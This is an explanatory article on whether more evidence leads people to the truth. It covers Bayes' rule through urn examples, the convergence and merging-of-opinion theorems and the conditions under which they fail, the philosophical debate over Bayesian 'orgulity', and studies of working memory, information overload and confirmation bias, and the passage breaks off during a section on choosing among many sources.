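# Information overload, the limits of memory, and whether more evidence leads people to the truth

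## The question and the basic concepts

Researchers in probability theory, psychology, economics, political science and philosophy study whether people come to believe the truth once they have enough evidence. The common-sense view is that they do. A court hears another witness, a doctor orders another test and a health ministry prints another leaflet because they expect more information to bring somebody's belief closer to the facts. On this view, people who still disagree have not yet seen enough evidence.

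Researchers who study how the public learns about science call one version of this view the deficit model. It holds that people get scientific matters wrong because they lack information, and that supplying the information will correct them. In a 2016 news release, *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication*, the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body of the United States, described the deficit model as the most widely held account of what audiences need, and as wrong. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (2026), reply that the evidence suggests only that textbook science knowledge is weakly linked to favourable attitudes to science. They argue that well-designed messages about risks, benefits or social norms do change beliefs, even when the communication runs in one direction. Both positions can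 be right, because information can change people's beliefs without leading everyone to the truth. It therefore matters how much beliefs change, in which direction, and for how long.

### Belief as probability

Judging how much evidence should change someone's belief requires a measure of belief and a measure of evidence. The usual measure of belief is a probability. A person's prior is the probability they give a hypothesis before taking in a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. Any evidence with a ratio other than 1 is a signal.

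Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for rival hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and evidence E:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

One urn contains 60% red balls and 40% blue, and another contains 60% blue and 40% red. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it, puts it back and draws again. A red ball is 1.5 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other (0.6/0.4). This likelihood ratio means that each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red urn by 1.5, and each blue ball divides them by 1.5. One ball is weak evidence, since someone who starts at even odds and sees a red ball should raise their probability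 for the mostly red urn only from 50% to 60%.

If we draw a hundred balls and 60 are red and 40 blue, the blue ones cancel 40 of the red ones and leave a surplus of 20. Since 1.5 to the power 20 is about 3,300, even odds become about 3,300 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. A thousand draws with 510 red balls justify exactly the same belief, because only the surplus matters and it is again 20, even though 51% red sounds less impressive than 60%. If the urn really is mostly red, the surplus grows by about 20 with every hundred draws, and the probability approaches certainty. This is the strongest case for the common-sense view, and mathematicians have proved theorems that extend it, under certain conditions, to much more than urns.

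In ordinary life, though, people have to supply the likelihood ratio themselves. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Coppock (2019) imagines a group of climate sceptics who read a report that the earth is warming. They initially give climate change a probability of 1%. They also think scientists can write more or less what they like, so they expect such a report with probability 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it is not. Bayes' rule takes them from 1% to 1.01%. It would take about 450 such reports to bring them to even odds, even if they treated each one as independent of the rest, which people who suspect a conspiracy will not do. Their arithmetic is correct, but Bayes' rule specifies only how to combine a prior with a likelihood ratio, not what either should be. This is why Coppock thinks it has mostly not earned its reputation as the "rational" way to reason.

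### Adding evidence on the log-odds scale

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the subject, recommends this form for understanding how strong a piece of evidence is. Its medical example uses base-10 logarithms. A patient's prior odds of having HIV are 1 to 100,000, which gives a logarithm of −5. A positive test has a likelihood ratio of about 500, which adds 2.7. The sum is −2.3, so the odds are still lower than 1 to 100.

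On the same scale, a red ball adds 0.176 and a surplus of 20 red balls adds 3.52, whatever the observer's starting opinion. Suppose Ann starts out 80% sure that the urn is mostly red, and Ben only 20% sure. Their log-odds are +0.60 and −0.60. After the hundred draws, Ann is at 4.12 and Ben at 2.92. Each has moved by 3.52, so they are still 1.20 apart, and they will stay that far apart as long as they agree about what a red ball means. In probabilities, however, the gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to about a tenth of a point, because both are now close to certainty. So opinions can merge, in the sense of becoming ever more alike, without Ben giving the evidence any more weight than Ann does.

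Percentages can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who began at one in a million would finish the hundred draws at a third of one per cent. In a survey, that person would seem to have ignored the evidence, even though they gave it exactly the same weight as Ann did.

### Four meanings of "toward the truth"

A claim that evidence moved people toward the truth could refer to any of four outcomes. Accuracy is how much probability people give to the true hypothesis, or how often their judgments are right. Confidence is how sure they are, rightly or wrongly. Agreement is how close their beliefs are to one another. Durability is whether the change lasts.

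With the hundred draws from a mostly red urn, accuracy, confidence and agreement all rise together, but they don't always, so one is not a reliable sign of the others. Suppose the urn is mostly blue, but the first three balls drawn are red, as they will be about one time in sixteen. Ann and Ben don't see the draws. Five friends each tell them about the three red balls, and they mistake these reports for news of fifteen different draws. Ann goes from 80% to 99.9% sure that the urn is mostly red, and Ben from 20% to 99%. They now agree almost perfectly, but they are wrong. A month later Ben has forgotten the reports and is back at 20%, while Ann is still at 99.9%. They disagree more than they did at the start, but forgetting has made Ben more accurate than Ann.

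The case is invented, but each of its parts has a counterpart in research. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, report three studies in which people received more and more information relevant to a judgment. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people do not allow for the limits on how much information they can use. The psychologist Hills (2018), in *The Dark Side of Information Proliferation*, reviews findings that like-minded people who share their views become more confident even when they all had the same information to begin with. Coppock estimates that ten days after people encounter a persuasive message, its average effect is between a third and a half of its original size. He adds that false information persuades people just as other information does. When an experiment finds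 that people moved toward a message, we therefore need to know whether the message was right before we can conclude that they moved toward the truth.

### How two people can move

To describe agreement, we need to distinguish several ways two people can respond to the same evidence. The table shows Ann's and Ben's probabilities that the urn is mostly red. The figures for parallel updating follow from Bayes' rule, and the others are illustrative.

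| Pattern | Evidence | Ann, before and after | Ben, before and after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel updating | two red balls | 80% → 90% | 20% → 36% | 60 → 54 |
| Convergence | five red, five blue | 80% → 70% | 20% → 30% | 60 → 40 |
| Belief polarisation | five red, five blue | 80% → 90% | 20% → 10% | 60 → 80 |
| Backlash (by Ben) | two red balls | 80% → 90% | 20% → 12% | 60 → 78 |

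In parallel updating, both people move in the same direction by about the same amount. Whether the amounts are "about the same" depends on the scale. Ann and Ben move equally in log-odds here, but Ben gains 16 points and Ann 10. The scale matters in real data too. In polls that Coppock cites, support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans. Relative to where each party began, however, support rose more among Republicans (90%) than among Democrats (70%), and Coppock does not think it obvious which increase is "bigger".

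In the table, convergence means that two people's beliefs move closer together. This differs from convergence to the truth, in which the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, because two people can come to agree on a falsehood. In belief polarisation, two people's beliefs instead move further apart after they receive the same evidence, as those of supporters and opponents of the death penalty reportedly did in a famous 1979 experiment.

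It is tempting to regard convergence as the reasonable response to mixed evidence and polarisation as the unreasonable one. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that this cannot be right in general. They group both patterns together as contrary updating, which occurs when one person's belief in a hypothesis H rises and the other's falls after they see the same data D:

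[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0

Suppose that A and B agree on how probable the data are under each of two hypotheses, and that nothing else is relevant. They then share a likelihood ratio. If it is above 1, both must become more confident in H, and if it is below 1, both must become less confident, so they can neither polarise nor converge. Five red and five blue balls have a combined ratio of exactly 1, so Ann and Ben should not change their confidence at all. Moving closer together would violate Bayes' rule as much as moving further apart.

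The result depends on them agreeing about what the evidence means. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by the same three psychologists, two managers learn that an employee has scored 50 on an aptitude test. One knows the maximum is 60 and thinks better of her, while the other assumes the score is a percentage and thinks worse of her. Both reason correctly from what they believe the score means.

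Backlash, or backfire, is movement against the direction that the evidence supports. Some writers use the word interchangeably with polarisation, but backlash describes how one person moves relative to the evidence, while polarisation describes how two people move relative to each other. Backlash is also easy to confuse with annoyance. Coppock imagines a progressive American whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner arguing for a wall on the Mexican border. Compared with what she would have said if he had stayed at home, her rating of the wall falls from 2 to 1 out of 100, her rating of other spending on border security rises from 20 to 25, and her rating of the uncle falls from 90 to 8. The fall in support for the wall is backlash, but on other border spending the uncle has persuaded her while making her furious. Because no one can observe the same person both with and without the uncle at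 dinner, researchers assign information at random and compare the group that received it with a group that did not.

### Where evidence can be lost or distorted

So far, we have assumed that Ann and Ben see the balls and remember them. Working memory is the small store of items a person is thinking about at one moment. Long-term memory is the far larger store from which a person can recall what they learned minutes or decades ago.

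Hills describes a life cycle in which people search for information, attend to it, comprehend it, encode it in memory and reproduce it for somebody else, with losses at every stage. For a ball from the urn, the hazards come roughly in this order:

1. Ann has to notice the ball while other things compete for her attention and for the few places in working memory.
2. She has to decide how much it counts, and may treat it as stronger or weaker than 1.5.
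3. She may want the urn to be red, and read a purplish ball accordingly. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: handling evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one would like to reach.
4. She forgets some of the balls.
5. After hundreds of draws she can keep only a rough summary, and has to fit each new ball into it.
6. She compares notes with Ben, who may have read the same balls differently, or with a whole group whose members each remember a part.
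7. Someone else may choose which balls she hears about, or make them up.

Confirmation bias can enter at several of these points, since it covers seeking, interpreting and recalling evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. (Coppock keeps the term for the seeking alone.)

Hills's main worry is that the losses are not random, and the urn example shows why this matters. Suppose the urn is mostly blue, and a hundred draws give 40 red balls and 60 blue. This time, Ann and Ben both start from even odds and take their memories at face value. Ann forgets half the balls of each colour, which leaves her with 20 red and 30 blue. The surplus of ten blue gives her odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of the truth. Ben remembers every red ball but forgets half of the blue ones, which leaves him with 40 red and 30 blue. His odds are about 58 to 1 against the truth, although he remembers 70 balls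 to her 50. After a thousand draws, with the same habits of memory, Ann would be practically certain of the right urn and Ben of the wrong one.

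## When unlimited evidence guarantees the truth, and when it does not

Now suppose that Ann forgets nothing and the draws never stop. Two classical theorems describe learners like her. In 1949 the American mathematician Joseph Doob showed that a single learner's beliefs converge to the truth. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins showed that the opinions of two learners who see the same evidence merge. Both theorems have conditions, and a learner who violates one can watch balls being drawn for ever and end up certain of the wrong urn.

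### One learner: convergence to the truth

If the urn is mostly red, each draw adds 0.176 to Ann's log-odds with probability 60% and subtracts 0.176 with probability 40%, so she gains 0.035 per draw on average. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value, so after n draws her total gain is close to 0.035n. The effect of luck grows only with the square root of n. After 100 draws she has gained 3.5, give or take 1.7 (one standard deviation), and after 10,000 draws 352, give or take 17. With enough draws, her gain eventually outweighs any starting point short of complete certainty.

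The argument works for any two hypotheses that give different probabilities to what Ann might observe. On average, the evidence raises the log-odds of the true one over the false one. Statisticians call this average increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two hypotheses make exactly the same predictions.

Doob's theorem extends to infinitely many hypotheses, such as every possible proportion of red balls. It assumes that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from Ann's own prior, that her observations are independent draws from the distribution this hypothesis specifies, and that no two hypotheses specify the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, her posterior concentrates ever more closely around the truth as her observations accumulate. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof, which Doob only outlined.

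The proof has two parts. The first uses the law of large numbers again. An endless sequence of observations reveals the long-run frequency of every kind of observation, and the frequencies reveal the hypothesis. The second part is that Ann's beliefs form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If she expected the next ball to raise her confidence on average, she should already be more confident. If she is 60% sure that the urn is mostly red, she gives the next ball a 52% chance of being red, which would raise her confidence to 69.2%, and a 48% chance of being blue, which would lower it to 50%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 60%.

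A martingale that has to stay between 0 and 1 cannot keep swinging between 40% and 60% forever. A ticket that pays £1 if the urn is mostly red, and always sells at Ann's current probability, illustrates why. If her belief kept swinging, a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly buying at 40p and selling at 60p, all at prices Ann considers fair. So her belief has to settle on what she would believe if she had seen the whole endless sequence, which is the truth by the first half of the proof.

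Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, states a version that does not need independent draws. It requires the evidence to be complete, so that it eventually bears on every hypothesis in question, and increasing, so that whatever Ann has learned by one stage is still available at the next. The second requirement amounts to perfect memory, which learners with a fixed number of memory states do not have.

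### Two learners: merging of opinions

Blackwell and Dubins compare two people's forecasts. After n observations, Ann and Ben each have a probability for every event that the rest of the sequence might contain. The distance between them is the largest disagreement they have about any such event:

dₙ = sup |Pₙ(A) − Qₙ(A)|, taken over all events A

If Ann and Ben initially give probability zero to exactly the same events, the theorem implies that both assign probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. They may disagree about everything else.

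QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, proves this by dividing the probability that Ben gave to the data so far by the probability that Ann gave them. Under Ann's probabilities, this ratio is a martingale too, so it settles on a number, which is neither zero nor infinite because neither forecaster ruled out anything the other allowed. Once the ratio has stopped moving, new data no longer favour either forecaster, which can happen only if they are making the same forecasts. In the urn example, where Ann starts at 80% and Ben at 20%, the ratio settles at a quarter if the urn is mostly red, because Ben gave the true urn a quarter of the probability that Ann gave it at the start.

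QuantEcon also simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 flips, both put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 64%, and their forecasts differ by roughly a percentage point.

### A prior of zero

No amount of evidence will convince someone who gives the truth a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A survey of the economics of learning, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), gives a simple example: someone who is certain that an unknown quantity equals 0 will never learn that it equals anything else. QuantEcon compares two such people, one certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Their forecasts for the next flip stay 45 percentage points apart,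 however many flips they see.

The condition must be stated more carefully when there are infinitely many hypotheses, because someone who spreads their belief evenly over every possible proportion of red balls gives each exact proportion a probability of zero. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) sets out the statistician David Freedman's results on this. If a learner observes something with finitely many possible outcomes, such as a coin or a die, they need only give some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small the neighbourhood, to converge on the truth. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, this isn't enough. Freedman showed that for any true hypothesis and any false one, some prior gives probability to every neighbourhood of the true one and still leads the learner to the false one.

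Doob's theorem allows for exceptions, but the hypotheses at which Ann would fail to learn the truth have a total probability of zero under her own prior. If she starts out certain of one hypothesis, the theorem still holds even though every other hypothesis is an exception. Miller replies that this objection applies to badly chosen priors, and that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions negligible in many practical models. He concedes that nobody can use the theorem to tell whether a particular hypothesis is an exception. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) suggests that Doob's guarantee may be all a Bayesian needs, but that a frequentist, who judges a method by how it performs whichever hypothesis is true, needs a strictly stronger one.

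Two learners who are trying to agree face the same difficulty. *Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) describes two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. Each forecaster gives a different one of these events a probability of one in a million, while the other gives it zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply to them because each rules out an event that the other considers possible. Vovk proves a version without this restriction, adding a gambler who bets against both forecasters. Either their forecasts of observable events converge, or the gambler's winnings against at least one of them grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

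### Evidence that cannot tell the hypotheses apart

Belot describes a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, and that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Tosses will reveal the bias but not the type of coin. A nickel and a dime with the same bias make any sequence of tosses equally likely, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. If Ann is 80% sure that the coin is a nickel and Ben is 20% sure, a million tosses will not change either figure, even though they agree about the next toss.

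Nobody would try to identify a nickel this way. In more realistic disputes, though, it can be hard to notice that both sides' theories predict all the evidence equally well, so more evidence of the same kind will not help.

### Misreading the signals

The theorems also assume that the learner assigns the right likelihoods. Suppose the urn is mostly blue, but Ben mistakes one blue ball in three for red. He sees red 40% of the time because the ball is red and another 20% because he misreads a blue one. That total of 60% is what a mostly red urn would produce, so he grows more and more certain of the wrong urn. This happens whenever he misreads more than one blue ball in six. If he misreads fewer, he still reaches the truth, but more slowly.

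Misjudging the strength of the evidence is less harmful here than misjudging its direction. If Ben read the colours correctly but thought that each ball had a likelihood ratio of 3 rather than 1.5, he would become too confident too soon. He would still settle on the right urn eventually, because he would overestimate the strength of the evidence from red and blue balls equally.

### When every hypothesis is false

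If the truth is not on the learner's list of hypotheses, the learner's belief settles, roughly, on the hypothesis closest to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The statistician Robert Berk showed this in 1966.

Suppose that Ann considers only urns with 60% or 40% red balls, and the actual urn has 55%, which is closer to 60%. If 550 of her first thousand draws are red, she has drawn 100 more red balls than others, and her odds for the 60% urn are more than a hundred million billion to 1. She will keep predicting 60% however many more balls she draws. Her calculation only compares the two hypotheses, so her near-certainty doesn't show that either is right. Two people who considered only these two urns would converge on the same wrong answer.

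Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, note that beliefs in Berk's setting may never settle on one hypothesis. If the urn is exactly half red, Ann's two hypotheses are equally wrong, and her log-odds move up or down at random with each draw. After 10,000 draws, there is about an even chance that her odds favour one of the urns by more than 700 billion to 1. Given enough time, she will become just as sure of the other urn, and then change her mind again.

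QuantEcon mentions a more natural case. An agent thinks that all the observations come from just one of two processes, when in fact each comes from a mixture of the two. The agent becomes certain of whichever process is closer to the mixture, and its forecasts stay wrong.

### Slight doubt about what the signals mean

A sensible person who kept seeing 55% red would eventually doubt what they had been told about the urns. Acemoglu and his fellow economists think the standard model is seriously flawed because it doesn't allow for this. They give the example of a university president who is deciding on a promotion and is told by the head of department that journal A publishes only exceptional work. She would be impressed if the candidate had three papers in journal A, and more impressed by five, but two thousand would make her doubt that the journal is so selective.

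The economists show that even a tiny amount of uncertainty among learners about how informative the signals are can prevent them from eventually agreeing.

Their example can be restated with the urns. Ann believes that a mostly red urn is 60% red and a mostly blue one 60% blue, give or take half a percentage point. Ben believes the same with 62% in place of 60%. For each type of urn, both also allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the proportion could be anything. As before, Ann starts at 80% and Ben at 20%.

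Suppose that 60% of the draws are red, however many are made. Ann expected exactly this share from a mostly red urn, so she becomes practically certain that the urn is mostly red. Ben expected either 62% or 38%. At first he attributes the difference to chance, but after enough draws he no longer can. He concludes that he was wrong about how the urns were filled and so can't use the colours to identify the urn, and he returns to his prior of 20%. If 62% of the draws were red instead, Ann would be the one to return to her prior.

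Here is Ben's probability that the urn is mostly red, if the share of red balls stays at exactly 60%:

| Draws | Ben's probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | about 97% |
| 20,000 | about 30% |
| 30,000 | 20% |

An observer who stopped after 100 draws would report that the evidence had brought Ann's and Ben's beliefs together. The paper proves that when the uncertainty is small enough, two people's beliefs become very close and stay close for a long time, but may then diverge. Both people interpret the early evidence the same way because it is coarse, but the later evidence is fine enough to reveal the small difference in their assumptions.

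This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because by the end Ann and Ben both expect 60% of future balls to be red. They still disagree about which urn the balls are coming from, and no further draw can settle that. The economists argue that people usually care about the equivalent of the urn. Someone evaluating a policy wants to know what it will do, and has little interest in predicting what the next research paper will estimate.

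For every standard model, some form of vanishingly small uncertainty ruins agreement, but other forms don't. In one family of cases, agreement is fragile if learners find large departures from the frequencies they expected fairly plausible, but it survives if the probability they give such departures falls off with size as fast as in the bell curve. Nobody can tell from a person's stated beliefs which case applies, so it is hard to say how often real disagreements have this source. But the result means that two people who nearly satisfy the theorems' conditions are not guaranteed to nearly agree in the end.

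### Do the theorems make arrogance compulsory?

Philosophers have a different worry, which is that "with probability 1" means probability 1 according to the learner. Nielsen traces the objection to Clark Glymour and John Earman, who pointed out that the theorems show that Ann is certain she will reach the truth, not that she will. Earman called this the theorems' "narcissistic character".

Belot turned the objection into a charge of orgulity, an old word for pride. Suppose that Ann watches an endless string of zeros and ones and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block forever. No finite stretch can settle this, because any stretch could continue either way. Suppose also that Ann is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would make her at least 50% confident that the string is periodic and another would make her less than 50%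 confident. Then somebody could choose the digits so that she keeps changing her mind forever. They repeat a block until she thinks the string is probably periodic, add irregular digits until she thinks it probably isn't, then repeat the whole string so far until she changes her mind again, and so on.

Strings that make Ann fail in this way are not rare, at least by one mathematical standard. In topology, this standard is defined by a game in which two players take turns adding as many digits as they like to a string. A set of strings counts as typical if the second player can always force the result into it. The second player can do that here by changing Ann's mind on every turn. Yet under the convergence theorem, Ann must give all these strings together a probability of zero, so she cannot allow even a 1% chance that she will fail. Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods fail on such strings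 too, but he objects to Bayesians having to be certain of success.

In one of several replies, *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger argues that the problem largely disappears if we read the theorem as a claim about a very large but finite number of observations. On that reading, after seeing enough digits, Ann can be as confident as she likes that she is close to the truth and still admit some chance that she is not.

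Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, gives up countable additivity, one of the axioms behind the theorem. Under this axiom, the probability that one of infinitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because equal chances would add up to either zero or infinity. Some Bayesians reject the axiom for this reason, and without it Ann is free to doubt that she will converge.

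In 2018, Jessica Cisewski and colleagues criticised Belot's use of topology. They read him as forbidding anyone to give probability zero to a topologically typical set, and they showed that this rule has absurd consequences, such as ruling out ordinary beliefs about a fair coin. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach one half, but the strings of tosses in which it does are topologically negligible. In a typical string, the share of heads swings for ever between almost none and almost all.

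Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot wanted modesty to be permissible, not compulsory, so the fair coin is no objection to his view. They then extend Elga's reply by constructing probabilities that are not countably additive and that give failure a positive probability in every case where failure is typical.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), some of them Cisewski's co-authors, examined in *Deceptive Credences* what these modest learners go on to believe. One such learner starts by giving a 30% probability to the hypothesis that the share of ones will swing for ever between the two extremes. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions, every string except one eventually drives that probability to zero, even if the hypothesis is true of that string. The learner has therefore admitted a 30% chance of becoming certain of a falsehood,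 but once certain, she acts exactly as if she had never admitted it. Gong and colleagues reasonably doubt that this counts as modesty.

Belot's topology looks like the weakest part of his case, since the fair coin shows that "typical" in the topological sense has little to do with "likely". Even Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy for ignoring it. Glymour and Earman's objection survives, but how much it matters depends on the question. If Ann wants to learn the proportion of red balls in an urn, an outsider can check that she will learn it whatever it is, because Freedman's result covers every possible proportion. For a question that no finite amount of evidence can settle, there may be no such check, and then Ann's certainty that she will succeed gives no one else a reason to expect it.

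### How much evidence is enough?

Even when every condition holds, the theorems describe only a limit and don't specify how long it takes to reach it. Vovk considers it a big disadvantage of both his own theorem and Blackwell and Dubins's original that they are "merely asymptotic".

The beliefs of QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist can merge slowly. After 600 flips they almost agree about the next flip, but their largest disagreement about the probability of any long-run event is still 23 percentage points. In a second simulation, with 80 coins whose biases were drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest disagreement was below 30 points for only 14% of the coins after 500 flips, and for 68% after 2,000. Beliefs merged most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had considered such coins so unlikely.

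Weak evidence is slower still. Ann needs a hundred balls to reach odds of about 3,300 to 1 when the urns are 60% one colour, about 10,000 balls when they are 51% one colour, and about a million when they are 50.1%. Evidence a tenth as strong takes a hundred times as long. At one ball a day, that is a little over three months, 28 years and nearly 2,800 years. Even with perfect memory, someone who begins at one in a million would need 47 years with the 51% urn to reach even odds.

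## How much evidence people can take in at once

Drawing the balls faster would shorten Ann's wait, but only as long as she could keep up. At a hundred balls a second she would see a blur. This is information overload, which happens when more information arrives than a person can process in the time available. Goette, Han and Leung (2019), in *Information Overload and Confirmation Bias*, take this definition from earlier work by Cheri Speier and colleagues. They give the example of grading thirty assignments, which is ordinary work over a week but becomes overload if it has to be done in an hour.

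### Working memory and chunks

Much of the limit lies in working memory. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller published *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which reviewed how many items people can repeat back after hearing them once. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), but only about five one-syllable English words. The words carried more information, though. A binary digit is one of two possibilities, which makes it one bit of information, while a word from a list of a thousand is about ten bits. People were therefore holding about nine bits when they repeated digits and fifty when they repeated words, so the limit could not be a fixed number of bits. Miller proposed that it was around seven chunks.

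A chunk is a group of items that someone knows as a unit and can hold in memory as a single item. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5, 2, 0, 0, 1 are eight chunks to a child who has just learned to count, but perhaps two to an adult who recognises the years 1945 and 2001. Miller described a psychologist who had trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single numbers, so that 101 became 5. He could then repeat back about forty binary digits, because each chunk contained more digits, although he held no more chunks than before.

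In 2001 another American psychologist, Nelson Cowan, argued that seven was too high, because people in these tests often group the items or rehearse them silently. He reviewed experiments that made both difficult, for instance by flashing coloured squares very briefly or reading out a list that stopped without warning. Most estimates fell between three and five chunks, with an average of about four. Some psychologists doubt that there is a fixed number. They think people divide a limited resource among all the items, and so remember each one less precisely as the number of items grows.

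People can still learn from more than four pieces of evidence if they can keep a running total. Ann can learn from a thousand balls by remembering one number, the surplus of red over blue, and updating it as each ball appears. But this works only if she knows in advance what each ball is evidence for, and if that doesn't depend on the other balls. A juror who hears twenty witnesses has no such number to keep. The ninth witness may matter only because she contradicts the second, and the juror has to have both in mind to notice.

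### Which of two signals to keep

If people can't process all the evidence, they have to ignore some of it. Benson Leung, one of the three economists, modeled which evidence a sensible person would ignore, and Goette and colleagues present a version of his model with just two signals.

To put their version in terms of the urns, suppose Ann is 55% sure that the urn is mostly red. She will see two balls, one after the other, and win a prize if she then guesses the urn correctly. She can process only one ball, and she must decide whether to use the first before she sees the second.

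If she could take in both balls, she would guess "mostly red" unless both were blue, since one ball of each colour would leave her 55% confident in "mostly red". If the first ball is red, the second can't change the best guess, so she loses nothing by using her capacity on the first. If she ignored the red ball and the second was blue, her confidence would fall to 45% and she would guess "mostly blue", which is the wrong guess given both balls. If the first ball is blue, the best guess depends entirely on the second, so she should ignore the first and wait.

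| Balls drawn | Ball Ann processes | Her guess | Best guess from both balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red | first | mostly red | mostly red |
| red, blue | first | mostly red | mostly red |
| blue, red | second | mostly red | mostly red |
| blue, blue | second | mostly blue | mostly blue |

Ann keeps a confirming first ball and skips a challenging one, which leads her to the same guesses she would make with unlimited capacity. She is right 62% of the time, compared with 60% if she always processed the first ball. She has no preference for a red urn and cares only about the prize, but anyone watching would say she had confirmation bias.

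Skipping a blue ball distorts her beliefs more than her guesses. After a blue ball and then a red one, she is 65% sure that the urn is mostly red, although the two balls justify only 55%. After two blue balls, she is 45% sure instead of 35%. So whenever she skips a blue ball, she overestimates the chance that the urn is mostly red by about ten percentage points, unless she allows for having skipped it. This does no harm if she only has to name an urn once, but it matters if she has to decide how much to bet or carries the belief into the next pair of draws.

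The argument applies only when one ball is enough to change Ann's guess. If she had started at 80%, even two blue balls would have left her guessing "mostly red", so it wouldn't matter which ball she processed. Goette and colleagues add that the result still holds if the challenging signal is slightly stronger than the confirming one. In a 2014 model by the economist Andrea Wilson, confirmation bias also results from limited capacity, in that case too few memory states.

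### The same numbers, shown in two ways

Goette and colleagues tested the idea on 260 students at the University of Bonn, who each played twelve rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the experimenters picked a "high" or a "low" computer at random, and the students had to work out which it was from the numbers it produced. Both computers generated whole numbers from 1 to 8. The high one produced an 8 in 18% of draws and a 1 in only 8%, and the low one did the reverse. An 8 had a likelihood ratio of 2.25 in favour of the high computer, while a 5 was hardly evidence, with a ratio of about 1.08.

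The students first saw five numbers together for 30 seconds, guessed the computer and reported how sure they were. They then had 30 more seconds to view up to seven more numbers. In the harder condition, the numbers appeared one at a time, and each vanished when the student clicked for the next. The experimenters paired each student in this condition with another who saw the same numbers at the same moments, but with the earlier numbers still on the screen. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would reach the same belief either way.

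Sometimes the new numbers were strong enough evidence against a student's first guess that the student should have switched. The table shows how often students got this wrong in each direction and how much less they changed their beliefs than the numbers justified. The shortfalls are in base-10 log-odds, where a red ball adds 0.176.

| | Numbers stay visible | Numbers vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Should have switched but did not | 27.6% | 36.8% |
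| Should not have switched but did | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Shortfall after challenging numbers | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Shortfall after confirming numbers | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The harder format, in which the numbers disappeared, made students less responsive to numbers that challenged their first guess but had no significant effect on their response to numbers that confirmed it. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the format made students respond less to all the numbers.

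The effect is not huge. The first row of the table shows 56 mistakes in one condition and 42 in the other, out of 152 in each (36.8% and 27.6%). The gap was smaller when the economists added the observations that lacked a usable partner, with rates of 38.1% and 32.6%.

The last row also shows that, in both formats, students fell further short after confirming numbers than after challenging ones, so they did not simply prefer confirming evidence. This is probably because the confirming numbers were usually stronger evidence and so called for larger movements. Goette and colleagues use "stronger confirmation bias" to mean that the bias was stronger in one format than in the other.

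The experiment also does not establish that students skipped the challenging numbers as they appeared, which is what Leung's model predicts. They may have taken the numbers in and then forgotten them. Either way, leaving the numbers on the screen made students more willing to change their minds, even though it gave them no new information. Goette and colleagues conclude that making information easier to process may reduce confirmation bias, whereas supplying more of it may not.

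### Choosing among many sources

Outside a laboratory, people usually have to choose a source before they can weigh any evidence. Amelio (2023), in *Can Information Be Too Much*, studied both steps in an online experiment. Participants first picked one source from a list of 10, 20 or 40. Each source came with two percentages: how often it would report truthfully if the hidden answer was A, and how often if it was B. Participants could see the percentages for only one source at a time, by moving the cursor over it. Every list contained one source that beat all the others on both percentages. The chosen source then reported A or B, and participants combined its report with a prior that Amelio gave them.

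Participants picked the best source about 70% of the time from lists of 10 and about 55% of the time from lists of 40. Amelio describes them as 18% less likely to pick the best source from the longest lists, but that figure is a regression estimate in percentage points, so it differs slightly from the raw gap of 15 points. Many participants stopped looking early. Their average choice was around fourth in the list whether it had 20 sources or 40, although the best source was equally likely to be anywhere.

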